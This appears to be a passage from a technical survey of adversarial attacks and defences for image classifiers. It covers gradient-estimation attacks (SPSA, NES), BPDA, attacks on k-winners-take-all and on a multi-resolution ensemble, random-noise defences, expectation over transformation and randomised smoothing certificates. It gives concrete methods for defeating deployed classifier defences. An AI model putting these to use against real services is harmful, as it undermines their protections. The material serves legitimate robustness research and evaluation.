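Random directions save no queries when an image has only two pixels. If it has thousands, a single direction gives very little information about any one pixel, but the errors cancel as the attacker averages over more directions, and a rough estimate is often good enough. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to reduce the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 94.5% to below 5%. The attack used 2,048 evaluations of the model, a third of the number needed to estimate a single gradient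 at two queries per value.

They also compared SPSA and NES with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which changes one value at a time. These are the accuracies of an undefended ImageNet network, originally 75%, after up to 300 steps:

| Measurements per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

ZOO ran without the shortcuts its developers use on large images, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. SPSA and NES performed practically the same, and Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free method was fairly unimportant.

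### Narrow and wide steps

An exact gradient describes the model in an infinitely small region around the image, while an estimate describes it over a distance set by δ, which may include several flat spots or breaks. For example, if the cat-dog classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, δ = 0.01 gives an estimate of zero, but δ = 0.1 gives (4, −2) again.

A wide step also gets past the ripple that misdirects FGSM. The margin in that example was 0.4 + 6d − 0.05 · sin(200d), with an exact slope of −4 at d = 0. The estimated slope is

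6 − 0.05 · sin(200δ)/δ

The estimate is −3.93 at δ = 0.001 and 6.54 at δ = 0.05. The ripple can shift it by at most 0.05/δ, so the ripple's maximum effect shrinks as the step δ widens.

NES is designed around this kind of averaging. It tries to raise the average loss over random nearby points rather than the loss at a single point. This average has a slope even where the loss itself jumps or is flat.

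But wide steps can miss a misclassified region narrower than the step. They give no information when every returned probability is exactly 1, and they often failed on Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed networks. *NATTACK* (2019), which proposes a different black-box attack, reports that NES did much better against some networks than others, and suggests that NES's estimates become unstable when a network isn't smooth.

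### Replacing a step that has no derivative

An attacker who has the weights can keep most of the exact gradient and replace only the part that blocks it. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, from the output back to the pixels. If one derivative is zero, the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the forward pass unchanged but replace the blocking step's derivative on the backward pass with that of a similar, smooth function. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

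Many defences clean up the image before the classifier f sees it, using some function t whose output looks much like its input. The natural stand-in for t is then a function that does nothing, with a derivative of 1:

∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at t(x)

When the cat-dog classifier's input is rounded first, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies the step to the unrounded one. PGD with steps of 0.04 first reaches (0.56, 0.54), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.5). The next step reaches (0.52, 0.58), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6), so the label changes to dog.

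The attack has to use the real function on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

They tested the method on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof, and seven of these relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In this table, the "before" figures come from the strongest tests by the defences' own developers:

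| Defence | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from pieces | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% |

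For randomised defences, the attack also averaged the gradient over many draws. This reduced accuracy to 0% on a fifth defence, which drops neurons at random. The sixth was a detector that its developers had not intended as a defence. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker ignored it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. In practice the search for the closest image is imperfect and often alters these examples, so the best attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

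The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

With thermometer encoding, for example, a black-box test can reveal gradient masking before anyone designs a special attack. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds six of the thresholds. Each bit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. Athalye and colleagues approximated this jump with a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises steadily.

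The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Their paper also reported a sign of masking: examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy further, to 67%. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training, so an attack using the ramp reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

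### Attacks that use only scores

Uesato and colleagues examined some of the same defences at about the same time. They call the gap between a model's measured loss under attack and its true worst case "obscurity". Nobody can compute the true worst case, but any stronger attack gives a minimum for the gap. These are their results, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
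|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transfer | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transfer | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network (ImageNet) | Transfer | 75% | PGD on the whole model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | PGD on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradient over random draws | 1% |
| PGD training (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA itself broke only two of these defences, JPEG compression and PixelDefend, and did so without any stand-in or any knowledge of how they worked. For PixelDefend, it arrived at almost the same accuracy as BPDA had. That agreement is reassuring, because the two groups used different methods and each built its own version of the defence. (Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images, since both the defence and the attack take a lot of computation.)

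The denoising network that won the 2017 NIPS competition did not mask gradients. It is an ordinary differentiable network, so anyone with the weights can run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. The original evaluation was described as white-box, but it used examples crafted on the classifier without the denoiser. This transfer attack barely reduced the defended model's accuracy because that model made different mistakes from the undefended one. A direct attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

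SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against the adversarially trained network, and SPSA succeeded while PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. If small bumps in the loss had been giving PGD misleading gradients, we would expect SPSA's wider steps to find more adversarial examples. This is moderately good evidence that PGD training doesn't rely on gradient masking, although SPSA can also fail when the loss is very jagged.

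These attacks show what an attacker can learn from a model's scores, but not whether the attacks would be practical against a real service. Uesato and colleagues chose their settings for reliability, allowing up to 100 steps with 8,192 measurements per step. At two queries per measurement, an image that needs every step takes about 1.6 million queries, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They also computed the margin on the logits, which a service may not return.

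SPSA has since become a routine check for gradient masking. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested methods that give some training images more weight than others. These methods tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, which, according to the paper, suggests that their gains under other attacks came from masked gradients.

### Substitutes trained on noisy copies

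Hashemi, Cusack and Keller's *Stochastic Substitute Training* combines scores with transfer. The attacker, who sees logits but has neither the weights nor the training data, needs a substitute that matches the target only around the images to be attacked, so the method adds random noise of several strengths to those images, records the target's logits for the noisy copies, and trains the substitute to reproduce them. The substitute's loss is the average squared difference

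(1/N) · Σᵢ (1/K) · Σⱼ [zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − z'ⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ)]²

where rᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ, z and z' are the logits of the target and the substitute, N is the number of noisy images and K the number of classes.

The noise serves the same purpose as a wide step in SPSA. Even if the target has no usable derivative, its logits change when the noise is large enough, and the substitute learns a smooth function that follows those changes. The attacker can then compute exact gradients on the substitute. The method uses logits because weak noise may change the probabilities by too little for the number format to represent.

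Hashemi and colleagues first used 100 MNIST images to measure how much the noise helps the attack. The attack needed an average L2 change of 1.57 when the substitute was trained on noisy copies, and 3.10 when it was trained on exact copies. An attacker with the target's weights needed 1.25, so with the noisy copies, hiding the weights raised the required change by only about a quarter. But the substitute trained on 2,100 copies of each image, and the attacker also checked every candidate against the target.

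The method then found adversarial examples with small changes against thermometer encoding and a defence that sets random pixels to zero. For two defences that detect adversarial inputs, including Defense-GAN, the attacker also had to see whether the detector had rejected an image. Hashemi and colleagues report that their method found adversarial examples that two earlier black-box attacks could not. One of these attacks was Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack, which learns from labels. A defence can therefore withstand a standard substitute attack but fail against a substitute trained on logits from well-chosen inputs.

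### k-winners-take-all

By 2019, defence designers knew that an attacker could average over randomness and replace a non-differentiable step. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to build a network on which neither technique would work. They said they aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than eliminate them.

Neural networks apply a simple function, called an activation, to the output of each layer. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the others to zero. The designer chooses what share of the values to keep.

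Suppose a layer outputs 0.51 and 0.50 and keeps only the larger value. The next layer multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by −3, so the result is 1.53. If a tiny change to the image turns the outputs into 0.50 and 0.51, the layer keeps the second value instead and the result jumps to −1.53. Because every layer selects values this way, a small change early in the network can completely alter which values later layers keep.

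Xiao and colleagues proved for a single layer with random weights that, if the layer is wide enough, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes the set of survivors. Keeping fewer values makes the jumps larger. When the weights vary and the image stays fixed, such jumps are rare, so training still works. (Networks that keep a fifth of the values or fewer train slowly, and the researchers recommend reducing the share in stages.)

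"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" predicts that BPDA will fail against k-WTA. It identifies no smooth function close enough to k-WTA to replace it, and argues that even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, where the errors would quickly add up. This argument applies to an attacker who replaces the activations one by one, but not to one who treats the whole network as a single function and compares its outputs at inputs that are farther apart.

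A sawtooth shows why comparing outputs helps. Suppose the margin falls with a slope of −4 as a pixel gets brighter, but jumps up by 0.1 at every hundredth of the pixel's range. The exact gradient is −4 almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows it brightens the pixel to lower the margin. But over a tenth of the range, the margin loses 0.4 to the slope and gains 1.0 from the ten jumps. The overall slope is therefore +6, and the attacker should have darkened the pixel. Averaging exact gradients from many nearby points would still give about −4, because the gradients leave out the jumps, so the attacker has to compare outputs instead.

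In the developers' tests, k-WTA networks did better than ReLU networks under every white-box attack they tried, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. All the attacks they name follow the exact gradient, which the activation had made useless. The developers also claimed that k-WTA resisted black-box attacks better than ReLU, but they had less evidence for this. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they ran one weak transfer attack that took no account of the defence, and did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

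*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) chose k-WTA because its designers had broken the gradient on purpose, whereas many other defences do so by accident. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the attack showed that the defence was vulnerable by running PGD for 400 steps and using averaging to estimate the gradient better. The attackers had access to the network's weights. They suggested that an attacker who could only query the network might also do well, but they did not test this. The developers' transfer attack had missed the weakness, but this reflects the limits of that attack more than the limits of black-box attacks in general.

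### A multi-resolution ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, in the hope that an attacker can't fool them all at once. Results have mostly been disappointing. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models that use several image-processing networks together were only as robust as the weakest network.

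*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a much more elaborate ensemble with three components, and claimed that it rivalled the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training.

The defence first changes the input by making four versions of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour, all at random. It then scales the versions back to the same size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three.

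The second component uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the final layer, the early and middle layers still mostly recognised the original class, and attacks on early layers had little effect on late ones. A single network can therefore produce dozens of predictions that don't all fail under the same attack.

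The third, called CrossMax, combines these predictions. A plain average of the logits would let an attacker win by fooling one predictor very strongly. Suppose three predictors give these logits for cat and dog, and the attacker has fooled only the third:

| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

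The average logit is 3 for cat and almost 19 for dog, so the attack succeeds against averaging. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, which gives the adjusted columns. It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes nothing here because both maxima are zero. Finally, it takes the median of each column (or the third-highest value when combining layers). The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the ensemble still predicts cat.

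The example also shows how this can hide gradients. The final score for dog depends only on B. Small changes to the other two predictors don't affect it, so the gradient contains no information about them. An attacker who follows the gradient works on B until another predictor takes the middle place, and then has to start on that one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage and called it a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". The random noise and shifts also make the attack harder.

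### The claimed accuracy

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The best earlier models reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the new results to 78.13% and 51.28%.

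The CIFAR-10 results came from 128 test images, so chance could shift them by several points. The headline accuracy for the CIFAR-100 ensemble is 48.16% against two attacks combined, but the same table lists 40.63% under one attack and 37.32% under the other. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the combined figure should be no higher than 37.32%. A likely explanation is that the researchers fed the finished adversarial images to the network again, and its random components let it classify some of them correctly. At 37.32% or lower, the ensemble would have ranked below the best earlier model on CIFAR-100.

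Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared several variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very likely not hiding gradients by accident. In one comparison, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with both in reverse order. Such a large effect from reversing the order could mean that one order really does block the attack, or that it makes the gradient harder to follow.

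Their other argument was visual. When they used gradients to change an image until the model assigned it to another class, the result often looked like that class to people too, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. They took this as support for their hypothesis that models with interpretable attacks are also robust.

The black-box attack in AutoAttack is a random search that uses the model's scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran it during development, but their final tests used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which consists of two gradient attacks. The published accuracies therefore don't measure robustness to black-box attacks. They report that the two gradient attacks they had used for quick checks accounted for most of the lost accuracy, so the black-box attack evidently revealed little further weakness.

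### The adaptive attack and its correction

Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024). They attributed its high measured accuracy to gradient masking by the randomness and the ensembling, and at first reported reducing accuracy almost to zero.

That result depended partly on a programming error. Fort (2025) described the error in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. It limited the change within each round to 8/255 but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total could grow by another 8/255 each round. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160/255, which is easily visible. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged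 the mistake in December 2024.

With the error fixed, the attack is weaker but still removes most of the defence's remaining accuracy. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from early 2025, reports accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62% under AutoAttack, and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48%. An undefended network would have close to 0% accuracy at this budget, so the defence seems to add some robustness, but far less than its developers claimed.

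Fort objects that the attackers used a small demonstration model from a public notebook. He attacked a stronger version, which combined predictions from all 54 layers of a larger network, and kept the changes within 8/255. His preliminary result on CIFAR-100 was an accuracy above 20%, which is better than 14%, but the 2024 paper had claimed 46.29% for a single network of that kind. Even Fort's own attack therefore removed more than half of the claimed accuracy, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the defence protects a tenth or a fifth of the images. A better attack could lower the accuracy further.

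Here, as with k-WTA, the decisive attack used the network's weights. It proved that misclassified images exist within the perturbation budget, but not how many queries an attacker without the weights would need to find them. The ensemble's random changes to every query would raise that number.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack on his model should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an attacked picture of a house that the model had labelled as a road, and one of the sea that it had labelled as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong label as the model. If small changes can alter what people see in these tiny images, some of the measured loss of accuracy isn't an error in the usual sense. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and a short list of answers makes it easier to choose the wrong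 one.

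## Defences that add random noise to each query

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble randomly alters its input each time it answers, and some defences do little else. The defender adds a small amount of random noise to each incoming image, classifies the noisy copy once and returns the scores. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, note that this takes one extra line of code and no retraining. The noise leaves the model's gradients intact, so it does little against an attacker who has the weights. The defence targets attackers who must estimate gradients by comparing scores. It can slow them greatly, but much less if they take larger steps or repeat their queries.

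### Why a little noise hides a slope

The margin of the cat-dog classifier is 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. Suppose an attacker raises the first pixel by 0.001 in one query and lowers it by 0.001 in another. The two margins differ by 0.008, which reveals the slope. Now let the defender add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both pixels. The margin then varies from query to query with a standard deviation of

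0.01 · √(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.045

and the difference between two queries varies by √2 times as much, about 0.063. The noise is eight times as large as the signal, so the attacker gets the sign of the slope wrong about 45% of the time. Ordinary users notice nothing, because the image (0.6, 0.5) has a margin of 0.4, nine standard deviations from a change of label.

The defender has to add fresh noise to every query, because the same noise added to both images would cancel out in the subtraction.

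An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. Averaging k queries divides the noise's standard deviation by √k, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. With 100 queries at each of the two points, the noise in the difference falls to 0.006 and the attacker gets the sign wrong only about 10% of the time, but each pixel then takes 200 queries instead of two. At the same rate, an attack that needed 500 queries would need 50,000.

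A wider step requires no extra queries. If the attacker moves the pixel by 0.05 each way, the margins differ by 0.4, which is six times the noise. This works perfectly on a linear classifier, but on a real network the slope changes over the distance, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the step grows.

### Expectation over transformation

Averaging repeated queries is a special case of expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker treats the randomness as a transformation t of the input and lowers the average margin over all its possible draws:

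minimise over x' the average of f(t(x')) ≈ (1/M) · Σⱼ f(tⱼ(x'))

where M is the number of draws. An attacker with the weights averages gradients, as in the attack that broke random resizing and padding. An attacker with scores averages those, and one with labels takes the most common label.

Byun and colleagues argue that averaging can't fully undo the noise, because a network is nonlinear and its average score over noisy copies of an image differs from its score on the clean image. Their example is the function F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared pixel values. F is zero for an all-black image, but adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d values raises its average to dσ². For a typical ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and σ = 0.01, the error is about 15.

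The average of F is too high by the same dσ² at every image, so the error cancels when the attacker compares the averages at two images, which weakens the example. In general, the averaged score can have a different slope from the original. But the deployed model also answers with noise, so the averaged score describes the model the attacker faces.

### The ratio of noise to step size

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) compare the defender's noise, which has standard deviation ν, with the attacker's step size μ. If the model is roughly linear near the image, a random step by the attacker changes the score by about μ times the size of the gradient. The defender's two noise draws, one per query, change the difference between the two scores by about √2 · ν times the size of the same gradient. The gradient's size cancels when the two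 changes are compared, so the noise's effect relative to the step's depends on the ratio ν/μ.

They prove a limit on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs, and this limit grows with

(ν/μ + √2/2)²

At a ratio of 1, the upper bound on queries is about six times as high as without noise, and at a ratio of 10, about 230 times. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is the wrong kind of bound. It shows how many queries are enough for an attack to succeed, while a defender would want a lower bound, showing that fewer queries will fail.

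The evidence for the defence therefore comes from experiments. Qin and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and an L∞ change of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps. They chose the step size and the number of repeats (1, 5 or 10) that suited each attack best. Besides NES, the attacks included Bandit, which estimates gradients with help from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, and Square, a random search that alters square patches and keeps the changes that lower the margin. Subtracting the published failure rates from 100% gives these success rates on CIFAR-10:

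| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Noise of 0.05 after fine-tuning | 92.4% | 48% | 16% | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 38% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 11% | 27% |

Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by three points and hardly affected a well-tuned NES attack. An ordinary network becomes too inaccurate with much more noise than that, so Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on noisy images before raising the noise to 0.05. Fine-tuning alone, with no noise at test time, cut NES's success rate to 59%, but Bandit still succeeded on 88% of images and Square on 94%. Most of the protection against those two attacks came from the noise.

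Adding noise to an adversarially trained network worked best, which makes sense because adversarial training forces the attacker to make a larger change and noise makes the right change harder to find. On ImageNet, the same combination reduced the Square attack's success rate from 84% to 61%, but accuracy without an attack was 58%, compared with 75% for the undefended network.

### Averaging or taking wider steps

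Qin and colleagues also tested EOT separately, with noise of 0.02, and concluded that it had a limited effect. Their NES results support this. On CIFAR-10, repeating each query ten times raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 56% within the same 10,000 queries, and to 66% with 100,000. On ImageNet, repeating queries made NES slightly worse at a fixed budget because it left fewer queries for new steps.

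The Square attack benefited far more. With ten repeats and no extra queries, its success rate rose from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet. On both datasets, the repeats allowed more than half of the previously blocked attacks to succeed.

The disappointing NES results are also partly due to the settings. NES used a step of 0.001, so the ratio of noise to step was 20. Ten repeats cut the noise by a factor of only 3.2, and it would have taken 400 to bring the ratio down to 1. Widening the step to 0.02 would have done the same without repeats. In another CIFAR-10 test, with noise and step both at 0.01, NES almost never failed.

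An attacker can widen the step only so far before the attack suffers. On ImageNet, widening it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender who can add more noise than the widest useful step therefore has an advantage, which is why defenders fine-tune the network to tolerate the noise.

Byun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with less noise. They ran six attacks on 250 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly, with an L2 budget of 5 and 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, while ImageNet accuracy without an attack fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%. Even noise of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel step (1/255), reduced the success rate to 29.5%.

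These attacks mostly ran with their default settings. Byun and colleagues considered larger steps but decided not to test them because larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. Qin and colleagues criticise this omission and say it leads to overestimating how well small noise works as a defence. Their own results support this, at least for the NES attack.

Byun and colleagues tested averaging instead. For HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only labels, they took the most common answer from up to 20 repeats. These are its success rates on CIFAR-10 against noise of 0.01:

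| Total queries | No repeats | Best result with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 repeats) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 repeats) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 repeats) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 repeats) |

Averaging repeated queries helps an attacker only when the query budget is large. Even with 200,000 queries, the attack succeeded only about half as often as it did with 10,000 on the undefended network. For two score-based attacks on ImageNet, averaging ten repeats of each query brought almost no gain, even with ten times the queries. Bandit did worse with averaging (9.2%) than without it (16.4%). Averaging can only reduce the noise, so the remaining problem was probably the attack's small default step or the way it handles misleading early estimates.

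Noise is also less effective against an attacker who can get search directions from a source other than queries. Byun and colleagues tested Subspace Attack, which takes candidate directions from the gradients of substitute models and uses queries to choose among them. It succeeded on every image without the defence and on 61.2% with noise of 0.01. They did not expect their defence to stop transfer attacks at all, because noise disrupts a search that queries the defended model, and a transfer attack searches on a different model.

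### Noise inside the network

A defender can also add noise to the network's features, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. One earlier method, Random Self-Ensemble, adds noise before every convolutional layer and combines several predictions. Another, Parametric Noise Injection, learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. In tests by Byun and colleagues, Random Self-Ensemble reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 91.3% to 83.4%, and Parametric Noise Injection reduced it to 85.2%. Adding noise of 0.01 to the input reduced it only to 90.6%.

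*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies feature noise as a defence against score-based and label-only attacks. It links the protection to the variance of the noise and to how the model behaves near the image, and finds that the noise lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Its adaptive tests on CIFAR-10 used EOT with five and ten repeats. The attacker had either 1,000 queries in total, which leaves a tenth as many steps with ten repeats, or 1,000 queries for every repeat. EOT weakened the randomised defences even when the total was fixed at 1,000, but feature noise remained more robust than input noise.

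That result compares two kinds of noise, and averaging weakened both. The paper leaves transfer attacks to future work. There is little reason to expect feature noise to do much better against them, because it too leaves the network's average behaviour largely unchanged.

### Two comparisons from 2026

More recent work uses input noise as a baseline for new defences that alter the returned scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries each. Noise of 0.01 cost one percentage point of accuracy and changed the success rates as follows:

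| Attack | Limit on the change | No defence | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | L2, 1.0 | 82.68% | 11.63% |
| Square | L2, 1.0 | 87.76% | 24.92% |
| Bandit | L∞, 0.05 | 98.03% | 41.47% |
| Square | L∞, 0.05 | 99.38% | 80.52% |
| SignHunter | L∞, 0.05 | 98.97% | 66.49% |
| BruSLe | L0 | 79.78% | 82.9% |

Bandit succeeded 11.63% of the time under an L2 limit, and Square succeeded 80.52% of the time under an L∞ limit. Because the limits differ, these rates alone don't show that noise stops attacks that estimate gradients but not those that search at random. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, as the L∞ limit allows, gives an L2 distance of about 2.8, almost three times the L2 limit. Bandit's success rate was 30 points higher under the L∞ limit.

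Under the same limit, Square still succeeded about twice as often as Bandit. Random search may cope better with noise, because a wrong comparison adds one bad patch, whereas errors in a gradient estimate affect the whole image. Square may also benefit from changing many neighbouring pixels together by a large amount, which gives each comparison a stronger signal. Qin and colleagues found that Square failed more often when its patches were smaller, which supports the second explanation. The table doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and Square was also slightly stronger than Bandit when there was no defence.

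BruSLe replaces the values of a small number of pixels outright. Noise of 0.01 is tiny next to such a replacement and gave no protection at all. (The three-point rise in its success rate could be chance, or images that the noise itself pushed over the boundary.)

Fu, Guo and Luo ran the Square attack on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They used 1,000 images that the undefended networks classified correctly, so undefended accuracy started at 100%. The attack reduced a WideResNet's accuracy to 1.6% without a defence, 46.4% with noise of 0.01 and 53.3% with noise of 0.02. Without an attack, these noise levels lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 4.2 points respectively. MaxViT, a more robust network, kept 15.1% accuracy under attack without a defence and 73.0% with noise of 0.02.

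They also modified Square to occasionally accept worse candidates, or to reverse direction when it got stuck. These changes were meant for defences that distort the scores, and they mostly weakened the attack against noise. None of the changes averaged repeated queries. Averaging considerably raised Square's success rate in the tests by Qin and colleagues, so 53.3% probably overestimates the WideResNet's robustness.

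The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. With noise of 0.01 on ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues report that Square succeeded on 83.49% of images against a ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries. Fu, Guo and Luo report the equivalent of 53.6% against the WideResNet after 2,500 queries. The different networks and attack settings may explain part of the gap.

How a success is counted could matter too. If a noisy model misclassifies some altered image 1% of the time, an attacker who submits that image 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer. Whether this is a successful attack depends on the application. One wrong answer may be enough to get past a filter, but not to fool a camera that classifies the same object many times. An evaluation of a randomised defence should therefore include how often the finished adversarial example works when the noise is redrawn.

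### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing also uses Gaussian noise, but it returns the most common prediction across many noisy copies of the input, which removes most of the randomness that the other defences depend on. Qin and colleagues point out that this gives attackers a more accurate gradient estimate and that every query takes much more computation.

What the defender gets in return is a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the label can't change within an L2 distance of

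R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label (at least half), and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.25 and 90% of the copies are labelled cat, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.32.

The proof rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and most of the new cloud still covers the same region as the old one. Even in the worst case, with the misclassified region placed exactly where the cloud is heading, the share of cat votes can't fall below

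Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.2 leaves cat with at least 68% of the votes, and its share could fall to 50% only if the change reached 0.32. No adversarial example exists within the radius, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker can see.

The defender has to estimate p from a finite sample of copies. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, this limits the radius the defender can certify to about 0.62, even if the model is more robust than that. There is also a small chance that the sample gives a bound on p that is too high.

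These distances are short. An L2 change of 0.32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 1.5 of the 255 steps, far less than the usual L∞ budget of 8. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but p usually falls because the network has to recognise noisier images. Byun and colleagues note that certified defences use a σ of at least 0.25, compared with 0.01 for small-noise defences. At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the formula gives a guaranteed radius of only 0.013.

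### Black-box attacks on smoothed classifiers

Randomized smoothing gives no guarantee outside the certified radius, so an attacker may still find adversarial examples there. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence against state-of-the-art black-box attacks. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that defeated the attacks while preserving accuracy. Tuning smoothing for the largest certificate therefore may not give the best protection against black-box attacks.

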